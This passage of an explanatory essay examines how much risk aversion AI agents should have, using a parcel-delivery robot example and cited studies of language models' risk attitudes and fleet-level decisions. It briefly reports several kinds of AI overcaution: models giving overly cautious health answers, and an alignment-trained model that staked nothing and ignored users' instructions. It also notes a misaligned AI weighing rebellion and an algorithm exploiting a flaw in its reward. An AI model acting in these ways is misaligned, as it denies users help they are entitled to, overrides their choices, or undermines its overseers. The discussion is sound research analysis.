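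A poor posterior is a stronger reason, because better planning doesn't fix it. Planners tend to choose plans they have overrated, since overrating a plan makes it more likely to be chosen. Marking down the most uncertain plans can therefore make Rob's estimates more accurate. However, a curve across hypotheses can't guard against a danger that none of them includes. Rob needs a rule that responds directly to unfamiliar situations, or a ban on certain actions, to guard against that.

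Caution can also help an agent whose designers judge it only on average performance. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) studies agents that maximise reward while keeping some kind of harm below a limit. It cites earlier experiments suggesting that stricter, risk-sensitive limits can improve performance even under risk-neutral scoring. It also points out that a limit on average harm allows an agent to mix rare catastrophes with frequent, overly conservative behaviour. For example, a delivery robot could meet a limit of one collision per 100 runs by staying parked for 99 of them and driving recklessly on the last.

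Unnecessary caution also harms people. *The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* (2025) argues that language models' overly cautious answers to health questions are unethical and dangerous. It also opposes tailoring a model's caution to users' mental health, criminal records or finances, because users would have to give AI companies private information. An engineer who wants to match each user's attitude to risk therefore has to ask a few questions about gambles instead of using a detailed profile.

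To justify extra caution, an engineer should be able to say what danger it guards against, how much of Alice's caution the reward already contains, how much she loses through the extra caution, and what evidence would end it. In the garden example, Rob thinks there is a 20% chance that Alice minds if he crosses. The engineer could write that this figure is a guess, that the reward already includes her dislike of coin tosses, and that Rob should use 30% until she answers. At 30%, Rob takes the route around the garden, which delivers 49 parcels. At 20%, crossing would be worth 51.8 sure parcels to her, so if the original figure was right, she loses the equivalent of 2.8 sure parcels with each detour, and she can judge whether the extra caution is worth that loss.

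One safety proposal for language models specifies how much caution to add. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained models to be risk-averse about their own resources. The idea comes from Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, who argue that a misaligned but risk-averse AI would rather accept a modest payment for cooperating than gamble on a rebellion. This caution is meant to protect people from the model and does not depend on any user's risk preferences.

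Dhoot and colleagues chose an exponential utility with a coefficient of 0.01 per dollar as the target. A model that meets this target values an even chance of $100 or nothing at about $38, so it should take a sure $40 instead. It should also prefer a 75% chance of $600 to a sure $5. The team wrote descriptions of a character with this attitude, including the trait "risk-averse, not timid", and trained four models to behave as if they had the description in front of them. They also tested whether the models turned down bets that the target favours.

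When the researchers changed the format of the questions, the best versions of two Qwen models chose the intended option 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46–57% for models trained directly on examples of risk-averse choices. But the larger of two Gemma models was too cautious on every question that tested how precisely it had learned the target. All four models also developed a stronger preference for immediate rewards, which nobody had intended.

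The training carried over, though more weakly, to money that a model held for someone else, which is the most relevant result for a user like Alice. Suppose her own attitude matches the target, so she values the $100 gamble at $38. If the model added its own risk aversion to hers and the coefficient doubled to 0.02, it would value the gamble at about $28 and turn it down for a sure $30. Dhoot and colleagues did not test whether the two attitudes add up this way.

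### Does alignment training make language models too cautious?

Ordinary alignment training may also add caution in an amount nobody chose. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) measured the risk attitudes of 50 language models with a direct question, a rating scale and three investment tasks. They then trained five models to be harmless, helpful and honest, using only about 60 examples for each principle, such as a refusal to explain how to make a bomb. Across the five models, a 10% improvement on questions about these principles reduced risk-taking by 2–8%.

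The effect was largest in Mistral, a small model with little prior alignment training. In one task, each model received $10 and could stake any part of it on a bet with a 67% chance of losing the stake and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times that amount. Mistral staked an average of $5.65 before training and $1.05 after training on all three principles.

This shows that training added caution, but not that the caution was excessive. The wording doesn't specify whether the winnings include the stake. If they don't, the bet gains about 16 cents per dollar on average, so a risk-neutral person would stake the full $10. Someone whose utility is the square root of her final sum would stake about $1.29, so the trained model's $1.05 would suit her quite well and the original model's $5.65 would be much too high. If the winnings do include the stake, the bet loses money on average, and even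 a risk-neutral person should stake nothing.

Ouyang and colleagues came closer to a test of double counting when they told the models what attitude to adopt. These were the average stakes in the same task:

| Instruction | Original Mistral | Trained to be harmless | Trained on all three principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be risk-loving | $8.16 | $9.00 | $0 |
| Be risk-neutral | $7.16 | $4.39 | $0 |
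| Be risk-averse | $1.78 | $0.10 | $0 |

The bottom row resembles double counting but doesn't establish it. When a user asked for caution, the original model staked $1.78 and the model trained to be harmless staked only 10 cents, as if it had added its own caution to hers. The instruction "be risk-averse" doesn't specify a degree, though, and Ouyang and colleagues did not measure what any real user wanted. The model trained on all three principles staked nothing whatever the instruction, so it was ignoring the instruction rather than adding to it.

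The pattern also disappeared in a more realistic task, in which the models divided money between a share index fund and government bonds. When told to be risk-averse, the original model scored the fund 3.56 out of 10 and the model trained on all three principles scored it 3.61, so the training did not make the model more cautious when it already had the instruction.

Ouyang and colleagues are not sure why the training has this effect. In the earlier version of the study, *How Ethical Should AI Be?* (2024), they suggested that the reward used in alignment training might implicitly favour actions that reduce risk. This could be true of models trained with human feedback, but in their own experiments they trained the models on example answers, without a reward.

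The effect may also extend from choices to predictions. In the earlier version, Mistral read transcripts of companies' earnings calls and forecast how their capital spending would change, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average forecast fell from 0.124 in the original model to 0.001 after training on all three principles. If an investor treated these forecasts as neutral and then applied her own risk aversion, she could be discounting figures that the model had already lowered. However, the researchers scored an answer as zero if it said the text contained no relevant information, so the near-zero average could partly reflect the model declining to forecast.

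Other studies of instructions also give conflicting results. In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025), language models set reserve prices, the lowest prices a seller will accept in an auction. The models set similar prices whether they were told to be risk-averse or given no instruction, which suggests that they were already cautious and the instruction added little.

By contrast, *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) found that telling models to be risk-averse made them bid lower in second-price auctions. In these auctions the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so the best bid is what the item is worth to the bidder, whatever her attitude to risk. On average, the models bid 2.67 too low without the instruction and 4.71 too low with it. Since Alice's best bid doesn't depend on her risk aversion, a model that bids for her shouldn't adjust for it at all.

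Some models are not cautious by default. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared the choices of 20 language models and 360 people on three pairs of gambles. The leading reasoning models' choices had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with those of a risk-neutral maximiser, while the leading conversational models' correlations were below 0.5. This difference seemed to come from training in mathematical reasoning. If the result holds beyond three pairs of gambles, a reasoning model is more likely to ignore Alice's risk aversion than to count it twice.

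*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) found more caution when a gamble and a sure amount had the same expected value. Most of the nine models it tested took the gamble in only 11–38% of these cases. But when the expected values are equal, even a very slight dislike of risk is enough to make a model choose the sure amount, so this result is weak evidence of how much money a model would give up for safety.

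To tell whether a model is too cautious, researchers also need its estimate of the danger. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) had six models and 100 people steer a drone, prioritise patients and invest money. They recorded each participant's estimate separately from the action chosen. Five of the six models kept nearly the same order from cautious to bold across the three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two tasks.

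The models' attitudes also varied less than people's. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) found the same in a foraging game, where Llama-3.3-70B was more cautious and less varied than the human players. A model with one stable attitude will be too cautious for some users and too bold for others, even if it suits the average person.

Behaviour in games is harder to interpret. *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 voluntarily entered about 45% of poker hands when playing copies of itself, while the three most conservative models entered 18–23%. But GPT-5.4 also won the most hands when the models played each other, so it may simply have had a different idea of good play.

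Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, propose matching a model to a particular user's attitude to risk. Developers survey the user to find her utility curve, use the curve to generate choices between gambles, and train the model to make the same choices. If this works, the user's attitude replaces the model's own, so the two aren't added together. In their tests, written instructions moved models in the right direction but not by a controlled amount, while further training was more reliable.

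*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single model to follow a risk level that can change from one request to the next. A developer can still misuse this control by choosing a risk-averse setting when the outcomes are already scored with Alice's utility. In that case the right setting is neutral, however risk-averse she is.

An experiment could show whether a model counts caution twice. Researchers would measure a user's utility for parcels, then ask the model to choose for her between a sure 4 points and an even chance of 0 or 10. They would explain that the points are her utilities and already include her dislike of risk. The gamble averages 5 points, so the model should take it. If it could correctly explain what the points meant but still regularly chose the sure 4, it would be adding its own caution to hers.

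## How each kind of caution changes across many deployments

A company that sells Rob will run thousands of copies. Good and bad luck in separate runs partly cancel out, but every copy has the same mistakes in its reward. The right amount of caution can therefore depend on whether an engineer is considering one run or all of them.

### Acting for a user or for a designer

Thoma asks whether an artificial agent should be seen as acting for what she calls a low-level agent, such as the user, or for a high-level agent, such as a designer or regulator who can control many copies at once. A driver may face a life-or-death choice once, if ever, while the designer of a self-driving car decides in advance how every copy will handle that choice. Nobody had this much control over human drivers, because they have little time to think in an emergency and the law can guide them only so far.

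Thoma gives an example of a choice between saving one person for certain and an even chance of saving three. She extends it to a designer who must set one policy for 100 such rescues with independent outcomes. The safe policy saves 100 people. The risky policy saves 150 on average, and its chance of saving fewer than 100 is below 0.5%. Thoma makes the same argument about 100,000 cases in which a car can stay in lane or change lanes. Staying kills 300 people on average, while changing lanes kills 200 on average and has about a 0.7% chance of killing more than 250. She concludes that an agent acting for the designer should be risk-neutral in each choice, because this will almost certainly lead to a better total.

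With 1,000 rescues, the risky policy saves 1,500 people on average, with a standard deviation of about 47. A total below the safe policy's 1,000 would be more than ten standard deviations below the average, so it will practically never happen. The risky policy's average advantage grows in proportion to the number of rescues, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number.

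When the risky policy's average advantage is small, it takes many more choices before that policy is nearly certain to save more people than the safe one. If the chance of saving three people is only 34%, the risky policy saves an average of 1,020 people in 1,000 rescues, and there is about a one-in-three chance that it saves fewer than the safe policy's 1,000. With 100,000 rescues, the chance of doing worse than the safe policy falls below one in 100,000.

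### Curving the total or every run

A designer can be risk-averse about the fleet's total and still want each copy to take the gamble. Suppose her utility is the square root of the total number of people saved. The table shows how many people she would accept as a sure total in place of the risky policy:

| Rescues | Safe policy saves | Risky policy saves on average | Standard deviation | Certainty equivalent of the risky policy |
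|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 15 | 4.7 | 14.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 150 | 15 | 149.6 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 47 | 1,499.6 |

The designer prefers the safe policy for a single rescue but the risky one for two or more. If an engineer takes the square root of each rescue's result instead of the fleet's total, the safe policy scores 1 per rescue and the risky one scores 0.87, so every copy chooses the safe policy. The fleet then saves 1,000 people, although the designer values the risky policy at almost 1,500. Curving each step of a run is the same kind of mistake, because it also applies the right curve to the wrong quantity.

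With an exponential utility, by contrast, the certainty equivalents of independent gambles add up. If α = 1 per person saved, one gamble is worth 0.64 people and 1,000 gambles are worth about 645, so this designer always prefers the safe policy. But this utility function is hard to defend for a large fleet. Saving ten people already gives more than 99.99% of the highest possible utility, so she would hardly care whether the fleet saved ten people or 1,000.

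Thoma notes that refusing one gamble while accepting many is hard to reconcile with expected utility theory, a problem the economist Paul Samuelson raised. The square-root utility allows this combination here because someone with that utility becomes less cautious once a few people are safe. Thoma answers that the user and the designer are different agents facing different choices, so neither is inconsistent.

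The aggregate argument can also apply to a single user whose agent makes many small decisions. Clatterbuck and colleagues observe that many people would refuse a coin toss that pays $1,000 or costs $750, but more would accept 100 such tosses. The average gain is $125 per toss, and the chance of losing money over 100 tosses is about 7%. If automation gives people many more chances to take such bets, even cautious users may want their agents to act more like expected-value maximisers.

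### A thousand copies of the same mistake

Reward uncertainty does not shrink this way. In the garden example, crossing a garden instead of going around it gained Alice 1 unit of utility if she didn't mind and lost her 3 if she did. Rob thought there was a 20% chance that she minded. Suppose 1,000 copies of Rob serve 1,000 customers, and the copies are uncertain whether the designer was wrong to leave gardens out of the reward. Then either all of the customers mind or none do.

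| What the 20% describes | Average total gain | Standard deviation | Chance that the fleet does harm overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate 20% chance for each customer | 200 | 51 | Less than 0.01% |
| One mistake in the reward that all copies share | 200 | 1,600 | 20% |

If the reward is wrong, all 1,000 copies cross gardens they should have avoided, and the total loss is 3,000. The chance of this is 20% whether there is one copy or a million. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a similar problem with agents that rely on other software. If a travel-booking algorithm exploits a flaw in its own reward, every personal assistant that uses it will inherit the problem.

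A designer who averages over reward hypotheses makes the same choice for one copy as for 1,000, because the possible gain and loss grow in proportion. But if she applies a curved φ to the fleet's total, she becomes more cautious as the fleet grows. With an exponential φ and α = 0.1, she would let one copy cross the garden but would keep both out if there were two. With a square-root utility over the total, independent outcome risk matters less in a larger fleet, while a shared doubt about the reward matters more.

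Resolving the doubt also becomes more valuable. As with the seedlings, asking first raises one copy's average gain from 0.2 units to 0.8, before the cost of asking. An answer is therefore worth up to 0.6 units for one copy, but up to 600 for the fleet if it settles the question for every copy. A designer who would not pay for a survey for one robot should pay for it before she releases 1,000. She could also start with ten copies, so that a mistake would lose 30 units instead of 3,000, provided customers can notice and report the harm.

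The top row of the table describes customers who have different tastes. In that case about 200 mind, and the total is predictable even though Rob doesn't know who they are. Rob would learn little about the rest from one customer's answer, so he would have to ask each of them. A designer should therefore say whether her 20% expresses doubt about whether people in general mind or estimates the share of people who do.

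### When one fault affects every copy

Outcome risks can also be shared, because copies that run the same software can fail together. Thoma's calculations assume that the rescues are independent. Suppose instead that a fault has a 10% chance of making every risky rescue fail. Without the fault, each one succeeds about 56% of the time, so each one's overall chance of success is still 50%. The risky policy still saves an average of 1,500 people in 1,000 rescues, but the standard deviation rises from 47 to about 500. The fleet now has a 10% chance of saving nobody, and adding more copies does not reduce that chance.

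The designer's risk aversion matters again here because, with a square-root utility over the total, she values the risky policy at about 1,350 people instead of almost 1,500. She would still choose it, but would switch to the safe policy if the chance of a fault rose above one third while each rescue's overall chance of success stayed at 50%.

A shared fault is still outcome risk, so the designer's utility for the total across deployments already accounts for it without an extra penalty. Testing the software can reveal the fault, but asking customers about their preferences can't.

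Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that automated systems are often fast, numerous and correlated. They cite the sudden crashes that can occur in financial markets dominated by high-frequency trading. A designer who relies on the aggregate argument therefore needs evidence about both the failure rate of a single copy and how failures are correlated across copies.

### A representative or a tool

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two models of how an agent might relate to its user. A proxy agent represents the user, like a personal assistant who writes emails in an employer's name, so it should copy the user's attitude to risk. An off-the-shelf tool is meant to get good results, and its developers set or restrict its attitude to risk. Users can still choose among several tools, much as they choose a pension fund.

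Investment portfolios from the financial firm Charles Schwab illustrate the second model. From 1970 to 2014, $10,000 would have grown to $389,519 in the conservative portfolio, with a maximum loss of 14.0%, and to $892,028 in the aggressive one, with a maximum loss of 44.4%. An ordinary customer can compare these figures without answering a long series of questions about gambles. Developers can publish similar records for agents with fixed settings, such as how many flights a cautious travel assistant's users miss and how long they wait at airports. This is harder when every agent is calibrated to a different person.

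The case for a proxy is strongest when people care about risk for its own sake, like the client who minds her adviser's gamble even though it paid off. Such a user may also stop trusting an agent that takes more risk than she would. The case against one is that some users have reckless attitudes that endanger other people, developers share responsibility for what their agents do, and an agent with a different attitude may get the user better results.

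Clatterbuck and colleagues tentatively favour tools, mainly because people's most reliable answers about risk are broad descriptions of themselves, which are too coarse for fine calibration. Assigning users to a few preset risk classes may therefore work better than learning individual models, but this is not a reason to make every agent risk-neutral.

Developers need a default for users whose attitude to risk they don't know. Clatterbuck and colleagues object to Buchak's principle of adopting the most risk-averse reasonable attitude, because it gives more weight to exposing someone to a loss than to depriving her of a chance to gain. A developer who gives more weight to the loss is already being risk-averse on the user's behalf. If he then chooses a cautious default and adds a safety margin, the agent may be far more cautious than most of its users.

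Current language models differ in how they handle risk for users. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered nine models an even chance of 20 tokens or none, and asked them to choose for themselves, for a person or for another AI. Kimi K3 valued the gamble at 9.60 tokens for itself but only 7.76 for a person. GPT-5.6 Sol valued it at 9.50 in every case, which is risk-neutral on the study's scale. Five of the nine models chose differently depending on who would benefit, and all five were at least as cautious for a person as for themselves or another AI. Those five seem to act more like proxies, although they knew nothing about a particular user and were guessing what people in general want.

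### The costs of each choice

Thoma thinks both sides of her distinction have serious drawbacks. If designers copy the risk aversion of individual users, the fleet will almost certainly save fewer people. The designers would have to ignore this consequence of their own decision, even though they can easily calculate it, and the public might still blame them for the extra deaths.

If designers make every copy risk-neutral, the agents will sometimes act against the considered judgement of the people they replace. Companies or governments will also control decisions that many individuals used to make separately. Thoma thinks this conflicts with the ideal that powerful institutions should stay neutral when reasonable people disagree, as they do about risk. The user of a self-driving car may feel responsible for what it does, and have to live with the memory of an accident, although she had no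 say in how it was programmed.

Even if users and designers share responsibility, Thoma points out, they can't negotiate over a decision until they agree whether it concerns one rescue or 1,000. She leaves that choice open and suggests that the right answer may vary by context.

### People first or outcomes first

An engineer who wants to respect everyone's attitude to risk also has to decide whether to add up people's welfare before or after applying those attitudes. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, shows that the order can reverse a decision. Two people, both with Buchak's risk function p², can each have a welfare of 5 for certain, or a coin toss can decide which of them gets 11 and which gets 0.

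If the engineer first adds up welfare within each outcome, the toss gives a total of 11 however the coin lands, which beats the sure total of 10. If he first works out what the toss is worth to each person, whose share depends on the coin, he gets 0.25 × 11 = 2.75. The total for two people is then 5.5, so the sure option wins.

The same thing happens with a fleet. Suppose 1,000 customers each expect one delivery, and every copy of Rob can either deliver 40 parcels by the valley road or take the ridge road, with an independent, even chance of delivering 100 or none. The customers value every parcel equally but have the risk function p², so each customer values the ridge road at 25 parcels. These values add up to 25,000, below the valley road's 40,000. If the engineer instead adds up the parcels and then applies p² to the fleet's total, the ridge road is worth about 49,100.

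With ordinary expected utility, the order makes no difference, but the engineer still has to choose what to add. Suppose the customers' caution comes entirely from diminishing value, so that each customer's welfare is the square root of the number of parcels she receives:

| What the engineer adds up | Ridge road, on average | Valley road |
|---|---|---|
| Parcels | 50,000 | 40,000 |
| Customers' welfare | 5,000 | 6,325 |

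The fleet is large enough to make both comparisons almost certain, yet they favour different roads. The aggregate argument therefore supports risk neutrality only about the quantity that the designer has good reason to add up. Lives saved are a natural choice in Thoma's examples, but parcels are a poor one if a customer's first few matter much more to her than the rest, because extra parcels for one customer do not make up for another receiving none.

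Mogensen argues that respect for people's risk attitudes favours working out each person's prospects first. The reason for such respect is that a decision should be justifiable to everyone it affects, and in his example both people would reject the toss. However, someone who cares only about total welfare can't accept this method, because it picks an option that is certain to produce less of it.

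The conflict arises even without adding up welfare. In another of Mogensen's examples, one person faces the first pair of Allais's lotteries and another faces the second pair. The engineer can give each person the lottery they prefer from their pair, or give each the other lottery. Whichever ticket is drawn, the two arrangements produce the same set of prizes and differ only in who gets which. A theory that ranks arrangements only by how good their outcomes are, and treats people as interchangeable, must rank the two equally, even though both people prefer the first.

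The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who prefers to add up people's welfare first, replies that any theory aiming for the greatest total welfare must sometimes override a unanimous preference. Mogensen accepts that such a theory could be correct, but objects that nobody can then defend the result as a way of respecting people's attitudes to risk.

### The customer who loses the toss

If Alice's copy of Rob takes the ridge road and delivers nothing, she gains nothing from the fleet's good average result. Thoma similarly argues that risk-averse users have no reason of their own to endorse the designer's policy. Because the cases are independent, the policy does not improve the odds or outcomes any one user faces, and only makes her agent take a gamble she would have refused.

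One reply is that a policy can improve everyone's prospects before they know what position they will be in. Suppose a person is equally likely to be any of the four people in the two accidents. The safe policy gives her a 25% chance of being saved, and the risky policy gives her a 37.5% chance. Even a very risk-averse person should prefer the risky policy, because the only possible outcomes are that she is saved or she isn't, and the risky policy makes it more likely that she is. This is a good defence of risk neutrality in the rescue centre, but not in the parcel case, where every customer knows that her own prospect is a coin toss she values at 25 parcels.

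Another reply is that the winners can compensate the losers, although this is impossible when a loser dies. The ridge road brings in about 50,000 parcels for 1,000 customers. If the parcels are interchangeable, the company could guarantee each customer 45 and almost certainly have enough, and every customer would do better than on the valley road. Clatterbuck and colleagues quote the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's view that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only within an equitable system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. A company could meet that condition by pooling its deliveries, but not if it kept the surplus.

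Compensation also fails when the reward itself is wrong. If all 1,000 customers mind having robots in their gardens, they all lose, and no one has gains to share.
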